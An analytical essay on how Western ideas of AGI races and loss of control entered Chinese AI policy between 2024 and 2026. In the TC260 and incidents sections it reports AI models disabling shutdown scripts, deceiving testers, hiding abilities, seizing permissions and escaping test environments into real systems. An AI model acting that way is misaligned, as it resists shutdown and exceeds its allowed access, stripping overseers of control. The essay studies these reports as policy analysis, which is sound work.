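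The same investment round gives some evidence about the government's intentions. People had expected China's state chip fund to lead it. Instead Liang put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself and kept control. If Beijing had wanted to turn DeepSeek into a national AGI project, the round would have been a good opportunity to buy a large stake. But the state has other ways to influence a Chinese company, so it may not have needed shares.

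By 2026 Chinese companies were also discussing recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to catch up after Anthropic said its Mythos model was getting closer to recursive self-improvement. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

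The Western influence here is direct, because Chinese companies watch the American ones closely and sometimes hire their staff. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers AGI-Next, a January 2026 summit in Beijing. One of the main speakers was Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had come from OpenAI.

A government or company can accept AGI as a goal without accepting the theory of an AGI race. Chorzempa told Thompson (2026), for *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese companies took AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believed, but that they saw themselves as fast followers who could rely on the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first. Following would be a losing strategy for a company that believed the first AGI would give its owner a permanent lead.

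### A slower route through the physical world

Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from robots as well as software. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the idea as a loop. Researchers first build a model that handles images and sound as well as language. They add a "world model", which predicts how the machine's actions will change its surroundings, and then give the machine a body. The machine acts, compares the result with its prediction and learns from the difference. After many repetitions, it might have learned things that no collection of text contains.

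This loop would also make AI improve itself, but much more slowly than software writing better software, because robots need time to move and factories need time to build them. China makes many robots but struggles to make advanced chips, so the theory suits its industry. Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make the theory popular. A researcher who accepts it can avoid concluding that China will probably lose, which would follow if AGI depended mainly on computing power.

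Chinese interest in embodied AI is older than the chip shortage, however. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University began working on it in the 1980s, and in 2017 Zhu Songchun was arguing for machines that learn from the physical world. The chip controls probably made an existing idea more attractive.

Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are interested but not convinced that AGI is close and will change everything. She also argues that AGI-minded scientists are gaining influence with the leadership, citing technologies in the Five-Year Plan that they had recommended. For example, Zhang Ya-Qin had linked swarms of agents to collective intelligence in a 2025 speech on AGI. This is weak evidence because swarm intelligence was already one of the main fields in the 2017 plan. Her better evidence is that Zheng Nanning, who thinks AGI must perceive and act in the physical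 world, lectured the Politburo in April 2025.

She also warns that analysts can miss relevant work when they search for particular terms. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, and the institute presented its work as a contribution to AI+. Chinese organizations can therefore do much of what an AGI race would involve without intending to race.

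### Chinese replies to the "Manhattan Project"

Americans who call for a Manhattan Project for AGI usually argue that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had described a scenario in which China uses superintelligence to disable America's nuclear forces and subjugate the country permanently. Sheehan doubted this and said that nuclear security specialists also found it hard to accept.

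Prominent Chinese commentators mostly responded by questioning the Americans' motives or priorities. In a television interview reported in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu Songchun said that most company leaders who talked about AGI had done no deep research on it and used the term to raise money. In a speech that CSET translated, he complained that some Chinese bloggers exaggerated American technology and encouraged "blind worship" of the United States. Zhu had himself compared AGI to China's bomb programme in 2023, so he was not against a national effort. But he runs an institute that rejects the American approach, so he has an interest in persuading officials that Silicon Valley is wrong.

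Others thought AGI itself was a distraction. Qian cites Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who contrasted China's practical problems with an American pursuit of philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thought bringing AI to everyone was more important than chasing the "grand narrative" of AGI.

In September 2026, President Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry responded that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued a new name could not hide AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Jiang judged AI by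 its benefit to the economy, as the State Council had in AI+, rather than by the power it might give one country.

These critics knew the race argument and rejected it in public. Some might have said otherwise in private, and officials who took the argument seriously would have had good reason to keep quiet. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese officials' silence sometimes makes Americans at expert meetings wonder whether China is hiding a Manhattan Project.

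The closest thing to an official Chinese argument based on American projects appeared in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The Five-Year Plan had called for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology. A *Study Times* article quoted by Trivium China justified such measures by citing the American CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories, and "Project Genesis". This is probably the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. A Party journal thus used American mobilization as a reason for Chinese mobilization, as critics of race talk had feared. But the article was about dominance in future industries, and its argument would have applied equally well to other technologies, such as batteries.

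The dates give little support to the idea that American talk of an AGI race provoked AI+, Beijing's main AI policy. The government introduced AI+ in its work report of March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and eight months before the US commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. After both, Beijing expanded AI+ and mentioned general AI in half a sentence. If the race talk had frightened China's leaders, they would probably have moved money from AI+ to general AI.

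### Export controls and self-reliance

China does have one effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, its attempt to make advanced chips without foreign help. According to Arcesati, the government was planning up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for the chip industry. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. Chinese manufacturers aimed to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years.

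Chan attributes the urgency of China's push for its own chips to two rounds of American restrictions. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan and blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Biden administration then restricted sales of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, in October 2022 and again a year later. China had wanted its own chips long before these restrictions, and in 2014 it set a goal of becoming a world leader in them by 2030.

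Export controls also shaped the Five-Year Plan. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum, points out that officials wrote the previous plan before the main controls and treated chips as a normal part of industrial modernization. In the new plan, they wanted control over critical technologies. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China connects the export controls with the plan's measures to pool computing power and stop local governments from building wasteful data centres.

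Western ideas about AGI may have contributed to this indirectly. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite reports that the Biden administration adopted its chip controls partly to keep an AGI lead over China. If the reports are right, U.S. officials' beliefs about AGI changed Beijing's spending. Chinese leaders did not need to share those beliefs to respond to losing access to the chips.

This makes spending on chips poor evidence of an AGI race. China needs chips for phones, cars, weapons and AI+ as well as for training large models, and a government cut off from foreign suppliers would want domestic ones anyway. The same chip factories would be useful if the leaders later decided to race.

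Beijing's response to an offer of American chips is more informative, because the offer forced it to choose between self-reliance and faster progress in AI. When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers, Xi showed little enthusiasm, according to Arcesati. Officials moved towards letting companies use foreign chips for the most demanding work while steering other demand to Huawei and its Chinese competitors. Leaders who expected AGI within a few years and feared coming second would have had strong reason to buy as many H200s as they could. Beijing instead accepted slower progress in AI to support its own chip industry.

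## 2025 to 2026: loss of control and human extinction in official writing

The idea that people might lose control of AI reached higher levels of the Chinese system than the idea of an AGI race. In September 2024, a technical framework mentioned it near the end as a future risk. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. But two months earlier, the foreign ministry had dismissed American warnings about AI, and the minister of state security had listed six of AI's dangers without mentioning human extinction.

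### The April 2025 study session

On 25 April 2025, after Zheng Nanning's lecture, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was bringing unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for laws, ethical rules and a system of "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, the same three adjectives he had used at the 2018 session. The emergency system was new, and it was consistent with the Third Plenum's decision nine months earlier to list AI alongside food safety and biosecurity.

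Xinhua did not name any of the new risks in its readout or give details of Zheng's lecture. The lack of detail about the lecture is normal. In its list of study sessions, People's Daily Online describes most outside lectures with the same formula that Xinhua used for Gao Wen's in 2018.

Xi was more specific at the start of 2026, when he used the word *shikong* (失控, "out of control") about technology at a study session on future industries. *China Cyberspace* magazine's *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a commentary in a journal linked to the Cyberspace Administration, quotes him calling for the same system to deal in advance with technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data. But "future industries" also covers fields such as brain-computer interfaces, so Xi may not have been thinking mainly of AI. His phrase also belongs to a series of matching four-character expressions,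 like the one in Tan Tieniu's 2018 lecture, and in the quoted sentence he does not explain what might get out of control or how.

In July 2026 Xi gave the country's leading scientists a similar instruction about the safety of science and technology as a whole. He named AI and the life sciences as priorities for ethical rules, according to a collection of Xi's remarks on the Party website 党建网.

### The safety framework's second and third versions

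TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, wrote about loss of control in much more detail. It revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and again in September 2026.

| Version | How TC260 described loss of control | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A future ethical risk: AI might copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The first full description in an official framework |
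| 2.0, September 2025 | The same scenario, after a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence | A general principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0, September 2026 | A fault already visible in some models, as well as a possible future | A warning about AI that improves itself, and an appendix on managing agents |

The "leap" in version 2.0 brought the Chinese text closer to the Western idea of an intelligence explosion. In version 1.0, AI could have become dangerous gradually, whereas in version 2.0 it gathered resources and sought power after a jump in ability. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, an expert later wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the new principle was meant to guard against loss of control that threatened human survival and development. The expert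 also referred to AI "breaking loose". This explanation has less authority than the framework itself, but the regulator published it, which shows that the threat to human survival was discussed on an official website well before the *Qiushi* essay.

In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 wrote that AI was already showing signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升). It called for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process would exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. This is essentially I. J. Good's 1965 argument, without his term "intelligence explosion" or his confidence about where the process would end.

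TC260 also began treating part of the problem as a current risk rather than a future one. Its list of faults in existing models includes taking system permissions without authorization, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. In one, models altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a task. This closely matches a 2025 experiment by the American group Palisade Research on OpenAI's o3. In another, models broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems to improve their scores.

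Western influence on this part of the framework therefore came through experiments and incidents as well as theory. A Chinese engineer who had not read Bostrom could still worry about a model that rewrites its own shutdown mechanism.

The framework remained voluntary, and its drafters did not propose slowing AI down. They called promoting innovation their first priority, wanted regulatory "sandboxes" where companies could make mistakes safely, and suggested research towards internationally agreed rules on catastrophic risks. They also listed foreign export controls among the dangers to the AI supply chain. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

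In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a national radio website, officials and experts who presented version 3.0 to the public discussed contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source software and the division of work between companies and inspectors. None of them mentioned AI self-improvement or human survival, the subjects of the framework's most dramatic passages.

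Rules for AI agents had more practical force. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued guidelines that, according to Reuters's account in The Straits Times, require developers to become better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines also give users the final say over an agent's decisions and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. This comes close to passing the test of effect for loss of control, because companies have to keep the means to stop their systems. But regulators would probably have wanted such rules even if nobody had written about superintelligence, because an agent that deletes a customer's files or sends money to the wrong account is also a commercial problem.

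### Two Chinese accounts of superintelligence

In February 2026 Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*, interviewed Zeng Yi, who had drafted the Beijing AI Principles. The interview was prompted by an international open letter of October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In the excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng warned that even small differences between a superintelligent system's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. He concluded that it was "better to slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster.

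Zeng went further than any official text of the period in asking for a slower pace. He described the problem Western researchers call alignment, and doubted that their usual method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, would work on superintelligence. He proposed a remedy less typical of Western work, hoping that such a system could develop its own empathy and altruism rather than merely follow rules people had imposed on it.

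The interview shows that a journalist from the Party's main newspaper was willing to discuss human catastrophe and a slowdown with a well-known scientist. It does not commit the Party to a position on either, and China Daily added a note that the opinions were not necessarily its own. Zeng had held similar opinions for years and had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the interview is better evidence of what editors would print than of any change in his thinking.

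In June, philosophers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a more unusual account, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites the 2023 pause letter, the statement against superintelligence and an international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. It then rejects three assumptions it finds in such work: that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will develop continuously out of today's AI, that AI can be ranked in levels (as Google DeepMind does), and that AI is basically a tool.

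The alternative from Yang and colleagues is a theory of "spherical risk", based on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. They call this risk "existential", by which they mainly mean a change in how people exist, as they come to live inside systems that shape their thoughts and relationships. Humanity could survive in perfect health and still face this kind of risk. Yang and colleagues also discuss catastrophe, but English-speaking readers who search the report for "existential risk" may think it is closer to Bostrom than it is.

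The proposed remedy is an ethical contract between people and machines. An "Ethicist AI" would monitor conflicts, suspend those it could not settle and pass them to humans for a decision.

Western arguments are easier to recognize in earlier work by the lead author, Yang Qingfeng. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang 2025) compared several proposals for preventing disaster. One was "scientist AI", Bengio's plan for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Another was "superalignment", the use of weaker AI to supervise stronger AI, which Yang thought faced the paradox of the weak having to defeat the strong. He proposed that a superintelligent machine should treat humans as ends in themselves and shut itself down when told to, without arguing or copying itself. The English abstract credits "scientist AI" to "Joshua", probably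 because someone translated Bengio's first name, Yoshua, into Chinese and back again.

Fudan released the 2026 report for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its advisers included a specialist from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, so the philosophers had a connection to people who write standards. I have found no sign that official documents took up spherical risk or ethical contracts.

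### Xi at the World AI Conference

Xi opened the conference on 17 July 2026 with four questions, including how humans should get along with machines that begin to think and how people can guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. He then called for attention to the risks inside AI systems and the risks from their use, and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Chongqing news site 华龙网 used these last words as its headline.

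Officials had already included the demand for human control in ethical norms in 2021 and in Xi's own governance initiative in 2023. It became much more prominent when the Party leader made it in a keynote speech to an international audience, which gave later authors good reason to repeat it. That autumn, TC260 and *Qiushi* both used a nearly identical passage that runs from monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keeping AI under human control. Chinese officials who used this language after July 2026 probably took it directly from Xi, wherever it originated.

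The speech's call for "human control" could still be read in several ways. An engineer could take it to mean an off switch, a general could take it to mean that officers decide when to fire, and a censor could take it to mean that chatbots obey content rules. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a commentary from a Washington think tank that promotes American leadership in AI, Lee (2026) asks whose control Xi meant.

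### September 2026: "fearmongering"

American warnings about AI peaked in early September 2026, and Chinese media quickly passed them on. Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates a *Global Times* report of 10 September on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. On the same day, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) retold an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align highly capable AI. A month earlier, 余华莘's *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), a column on the news site Sina, explained existential risk, longtermism and Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" to readers interested in finance. It presented work by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as new, although the institute had closed in 2024.

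Dario Amodei of Anthropic then called on the industry to slow down. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) dates the appeal to 12 September. According to Lee, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". *Global Times*, which had just written about the danger of extinction, was among the critics.

*Global Times* was not necessarily contradicting itself. It had reported the danger as foreign news, and it attacked a proposed remedy from an American company whose chief executive had described the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A slowdown by American companies alone would help Chinese companies catch up. A joint slowdown could leave Chinese companies permanently in second place, especially if American export controls remained. President Trump had the first possibility in mind when he denounced efforts to restrain AI as a "sick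 conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

Some of the scepticism was about the danger itself. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* article, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by cutting its power, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. China has repeatedly cut off internet access, so it might well be confident in this approach. That confidence would be misplaced if an AI system had already copied itself to computers abroad, a situation TC260 had warned about since 2024.

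### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*. His ministry is responsible for foreign intelligence and for political security at home. Extracts on the Chinese financial site 金融界 show that he arranged the dangers under six headings:

- political security, which "hostile forces" could attack with deepfakes, rumours and automated social media accounts
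- cyberattacks, which he thought Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had made faster and cheaper
- espionage and leaks, including leaks through popular open-source agents
- unequal development, which he blamed on countries that restrict exports in the name of national security
- damage to social order from biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility
- changes in warfare, with AI used to find and select targets, as in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran

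Loss of control has no heading of its own, and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. Almost all the dangers come from people who use AI against China or use it badly. Chen took the most advanced American models very seriously as weapons that an enemy could use.

Chen's first concern was the Party's own position. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarizes his fear that cheap, persuasive, machine-written text could threaten the Party's leadership and China's socialist system. Lee adds that Chen imagined a convincing fake of a senior leader spreading fast enough to cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)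 reports that he wanted a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks as soon as possible.

The essay is strong evidence of what worried the Ministry of State Security, but readers would expect a head of counter-intelligence to write about spies and subversion. The day after it appeared, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, with the warning about AI that improves itself. The Cyberspace Administration was connected to both publications, so they probably differ more because their writers had different jobs than because they disagreed about whether AI could escape control.

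Lee sees the main Chinese debate as between control and speed. The security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration want to protect the Party's command over information, while the planning agency and the industry ministry want AI to spread quickly through the economy. A smaller group of scientists and officials worries about the most capable models. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. Lee thinks this group has much less power than the security and industrial bureaucracies. That seems right for September 2026, but two months later the group's main concern appeared in the Party's theory journal.

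### The sentence in *Qiushi*

The warning is a single sentence in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI internationally that *Qiushi* published on 16 November. Some parts of the sentence are more certain than others.

| Chinese | Meaning | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 更令人警惕的是 | What calls for even greater vigilance is that | Introduces the most serious item |
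| 前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象 | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints | Stated as a fact |
| 在智能爆发的过程中 | In the course of an intelligence explosion, or burst | Taken for granted |
| 有可能发展出与人类预期不一致的目标 | AI may develop goals that differ from human expectations | Possible |
| 甚至可能出现威胁人类生存的重大安全风险 | Major safety risks that threaten human survival may even appear | Possible, as an extreme case |

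These are the main steps of the Western argument, in the usual order: AI becomes much more capable, acquires goals that people did not intend, and then endangers humanity. Qing Yuan was also closer to Bostrom's degree of confidence than the Peking University scientists of 2021, who had called catastrophe inevitable.

Qing Yuan's essay uses the phrase "break away from" (脱离) with "constraints" (约束), but never the word *shikong* (失控, loss of control). A search of Party journals for "loss of control" would therefore miss one of the strongest statements of the idea.

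The most disputed term is 智能爆发. 智能 means "intelligence". Chinese writers use 爆发 for outbreaks of war or disease, volcanic eruptions, and sudden booms in sales or popularity. The more literal word for an explosion is 爆炸, and 余华莘 wrote 智能爆炸 when explaining how AI might automate AI research. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers read Qing Yuan's 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

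If they are right, the sentence may be about the rapid progress of AI in general and not claim that AI will design better AI. The context favours the reading that AI will design better AI, because earlier in the essay Qing Yuan described AI as able to "iterate" by itself and wrote that advanced agents already showed signs of continuous self-evolution. The choice of translation affects only how AI might become dangerous. Under either reading, the sentence ends with goals that people did not choose and a threat to human survival.

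### Its place in the essay

Qing Yuan discussed four difficulties in governing AI: its unpredictability, dangers that cross borders, the gap between rich and poor countries, and disagreements about values. The sentence appears under the second, after deepfakes of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, and the danger that military AI could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan introduced the threat it describes as more alarming than the others, but gave it only that one sentence in an essay of several pages, with no explanation or example.

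In the sentence after the warning, Qing Yuan wrote that all these risks cross borders and spread quickly, so no country can deal with them alone. The threat to humanity thus supports the essay's main argument, that the world needs common rules and that the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, should help make them.

The remedies are mild compared with the danger. Qing Yuan wanted better tools for testing AI and detecting deepfakes, red lines for AI, and the familiar system of monitoring, warning and emergency response, while leaving companies reasonable room to experiment. Qing Yuan wanted regulation to catch up with AI, whereas Western advocates of a pause want AI to wait for safety research. The essay advises countries that distrust each other to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which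 would leave the most dangerous AI systems until later.

On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay, including the sentence about human survival word for word, but without the remedies. The editors evidently did not regret the sentence, even though foreigners had noticed it and Xi had met Trump in the meantime. The repetition is weak evidence of anything more, because the second article is an extract with a link to the original and its headline mentions only "real challenges" in AI governance.

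### How much authority the sentence has

Matt Sheehan, who has studied how ideas become rules in Chinese AI regulation, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. He seems to be right. Zeng Yi's warnings were just as strong, but he gave them as a scientist in an interview. The expert who wrote about human survival in 2025 did so on a regulator's website. Xi's speeches have far more authority than any essay in *Qiushi*, but in the lines that official media have repeated most, he calls for human control and doesn't mention human survival.

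It is less clear whom Qing Yuan speaks for. The journal gave no post or institution for the author, and the name is probably a pen name. *Qiushi*'s best-known collective pen name, Qiu Shi (秋石), marks an article as the journal's own opinion and differs from the journal's title only in its tones. Qing Yuan (青原) has no such obvious meaning. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

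Several editors must have approved the sentence, and they would hardly have printed it if they thought the leadership dismissed talk of human extinction as foreign nonsense. We can infer that the idea had become acceptable in the Party's theoretical writing. The essay does not show that the Politburo had discussed or agreed with the idea, and it announced no new rule, budget or institution to deal with the danger.

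### Emergency management and Party control

Much of the official language about AI risk has domestic origins. The system that Xi requested in April 2025 adapts the stages of the Emergency Response Law to AI. Officials also began treating AI as a national security matter before ChatGPT's release. According to the commentary in *China Cyberspace*, a November 2021 Politburo meeting on the national security strategy called for better governance of AI *anquan*, biosecurity, cybersecurity and data security.

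This tradition explains why Chinese texts call for monitoring and emergency response where Western ones often call for a pause, but it does not explain why officials would write about an emergency in which a machine develops its own goals. Nothing in the management of floods, epidemics or chemical accidents would lead them to that idea.

The Party's wish for control explains a different part of the evidence. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's power, and Chen's essay supports this. The same motive may also have made Western ideas easier to accept, because a party that has always feared organizations outside its command is easily persuaded that software which ignores instructions is a threat. However, an official with only this motive would worry about Chinese users and foreign propagandists long before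 worrying about human extinction.

### The incidents of 2026

Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The obvious example was an American one from July 2026, when AI agents escaped from OpenAI's systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commentary in *China Cyberspace* attributes this to an out-of-control (失控) model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that in August OpenAI slowed part of its work on another model, Astra, because the model might have reached a critical level of danger.

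The story suited Chinese commentators because Hugging Face found American models too restricted to help it investigate the attack and turned to GLM-5.2, a freely available model from China's Zhipu. Both incidents in the commentary are American, but Chinese models had similar problems. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, Reuters reported.

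The incidents probably made officials more willing to write about loss of control, and they explain why TC260 listed it among existing faults in 2026. They cannot explain the warnings of 2024 and 2025, which came earlier. A break-in at one company also does not imply a threat to human survival unless one has a theory of what more capable systems would do, and the theory available in China came mostly from the West. By 2026, Qing Yuan could have found nearly all of that theory in TC260's frameworks without reading foreign work.

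### Diplomacy

China also had diplomatic reasons to present AI as a danger to everyone. A common danger strengthens the case for an international organization, and China gains influence if that organization is in Shanghai. In 2026 China helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe joined as founding members, according to Xinhua. In September Xi offered the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, help with language models, training courses and open-source software.

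Talks with the United States gave Beijing another reason. When Xi visited Washington the same month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xi called for joint efforts to prevent misuse and again insisted on human control. Neither government agreed to slow anything down, and Trump had said before the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

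The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's essay. jacquesthibs reports that Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails", while Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting gave few details. The timing is weak evidence that the essay was meant as a signal to the Americans before the talks, because *Qiushi* appears on the first and sixteenth of every month. An essay in Chinese that criticized export controls would also have been an odd way to reassure Washington.

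Diplomacy helps explain why the foreign ministry rejected one warning and *Qiushi* printed another. Amodei's warning supported an American company's plan for a slowdown, while Qing Yuan's supported international institutions in which China would have a large role.

### The power to define risk

A year before these events, Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, asked why governments that agree about a threat to human survival keep competing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argued that defining the risk has become part of the competition. Nuclear weapons and climate change have measurable effects, but nobody can prove whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Each country can therefore promote the danger it is best placed to manage.

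Dong argued that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasizes ethics, where it has experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which implies that no small group of countries should decide the rules. Dong was also suspicious of companies, which choose safety tests that favour their own methods, and of scholars, whose warnings make their own subjects more important. She still wanted technical research and emergency plans, and did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary. But she thought a single worldwide agreement on AI risk was neither achievable nor necessary.

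Zhou made a similar argument about the American debate of September 2026, describing the dispute over slowing down as a struggle for the right to define "safety" and make the rules. The foreign ministry implied something close to this when it spoke of fearmongering.

Dong's theory fits the way China used the idea of catastrophe that autumn, but it is hard to disprove because it can explain opposite responses to a Western warning. Chinese officials who reject the warning are resisting an American definition of risk, while those who repeat it are trying to take over the definition. The theory also concerns why people promote an idea, not whether they believe it or whether it is true. For example, OpenAI had a commercial interest in being seen as responsible when it admitted, truthfully, that its model had broken into another company's computers.

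## What secrecy hides and how influence can be tested

Outsiders can often show that a Western idea was available in China, and sometimes that it later appeared in an official text. They can rarely see what happened in between, because Chinese officials publish little about how they write policy or who advised them. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to help judge how strongly such incomplete evidence supports a causal claim.

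### What officials do not publish

Chinese policy drafting is mostly secret. China has had national rules on government transparency since 2008, but they exempt internal procedures and do not cover Party bodies, as Brussee and von Carnap explain in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (2024). The Cyberspace Administration counts as a Party body, so it does not have to disclose how it drafted China's early AI rules. One directive tells officials to "speak with a uniform voice" to the outside world. If one drafter worried about AGI and another only about online rumours, the published text would not show the disagreement.

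Some finished documents are never published either. The State Council released 88% of its policy documents in 2015 but only 68% in 2022. It is fairly open about laws that people must obey, but less open about science and technology. By early 2024 the science ministry had still not published its innovation plan for 2021 to 2025. After 2019 it also stopped publishing the value of its grants for national key projects, which makes it harder to check whether the state funded AGI research or only expressed support for it.

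Advice to leaders is even harder to see. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* describes *neican* (内参), reports that think tanks, universities and news organizations write only for leaders and can send to them directly. A leader's written comments on a report can start a new policy. An adviser's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with comments by Xi Jinping would be strong evidence of influence, but China treats such reports as state secrets.

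The secret reports are also incomplete. According to iNFOnews' *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, their writers have become more cautious too. China's leaders may therefore have heard less about AGI, or a milder account of it, than a well-read foreigner would assume.

Readouts of meetings are public but very short. The Politburo's April 2023 statement on general AI is 23 Chinese characters long, and analysts have argued about it ever since. Either a long discussion of superintelligence or a passing remark about chatbots could have produced that sentence.

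Official plans also do not cite sources. Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper on AGI lists its references, so its citation of Bostrom is easy to find. For a government plan, researchers have to compare wording instead, and similar wording is often a coincidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Someone who read only the Chinese and American documents could easily mistake this common language for borrowing.

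### Deletion and blocked access

Brussee and von Carnap found that 22% of links to Chinese policy documents stopped working within two years. Most broke for ordinary reasons, such as a website redesign. A document had disappeared from a site that otherwise worked as before in only 2% of cases, so a dead link is weak evidence of censorship.

But officials do sometimes remove material deliberately. In 2022 a United Nations report used Chinese government websites as evidence of possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, recounts that officials then took down several of the sources and later restored them without the sensitive parts. An edited document can mislead researchers more than a missing one, because they have no reason to look for the parts that were removed.

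Brussee also tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through internet connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad. About 10% clearly blocked foreign visitors, while most of the other failures came from poor networks. State secrecy experts have given officials a reason to block access by warning that foreigners can combine harmless documents into something sensitive. But Brussee found no sign of a single national policy, and the blocking was concentrated in particular provinces and cities.

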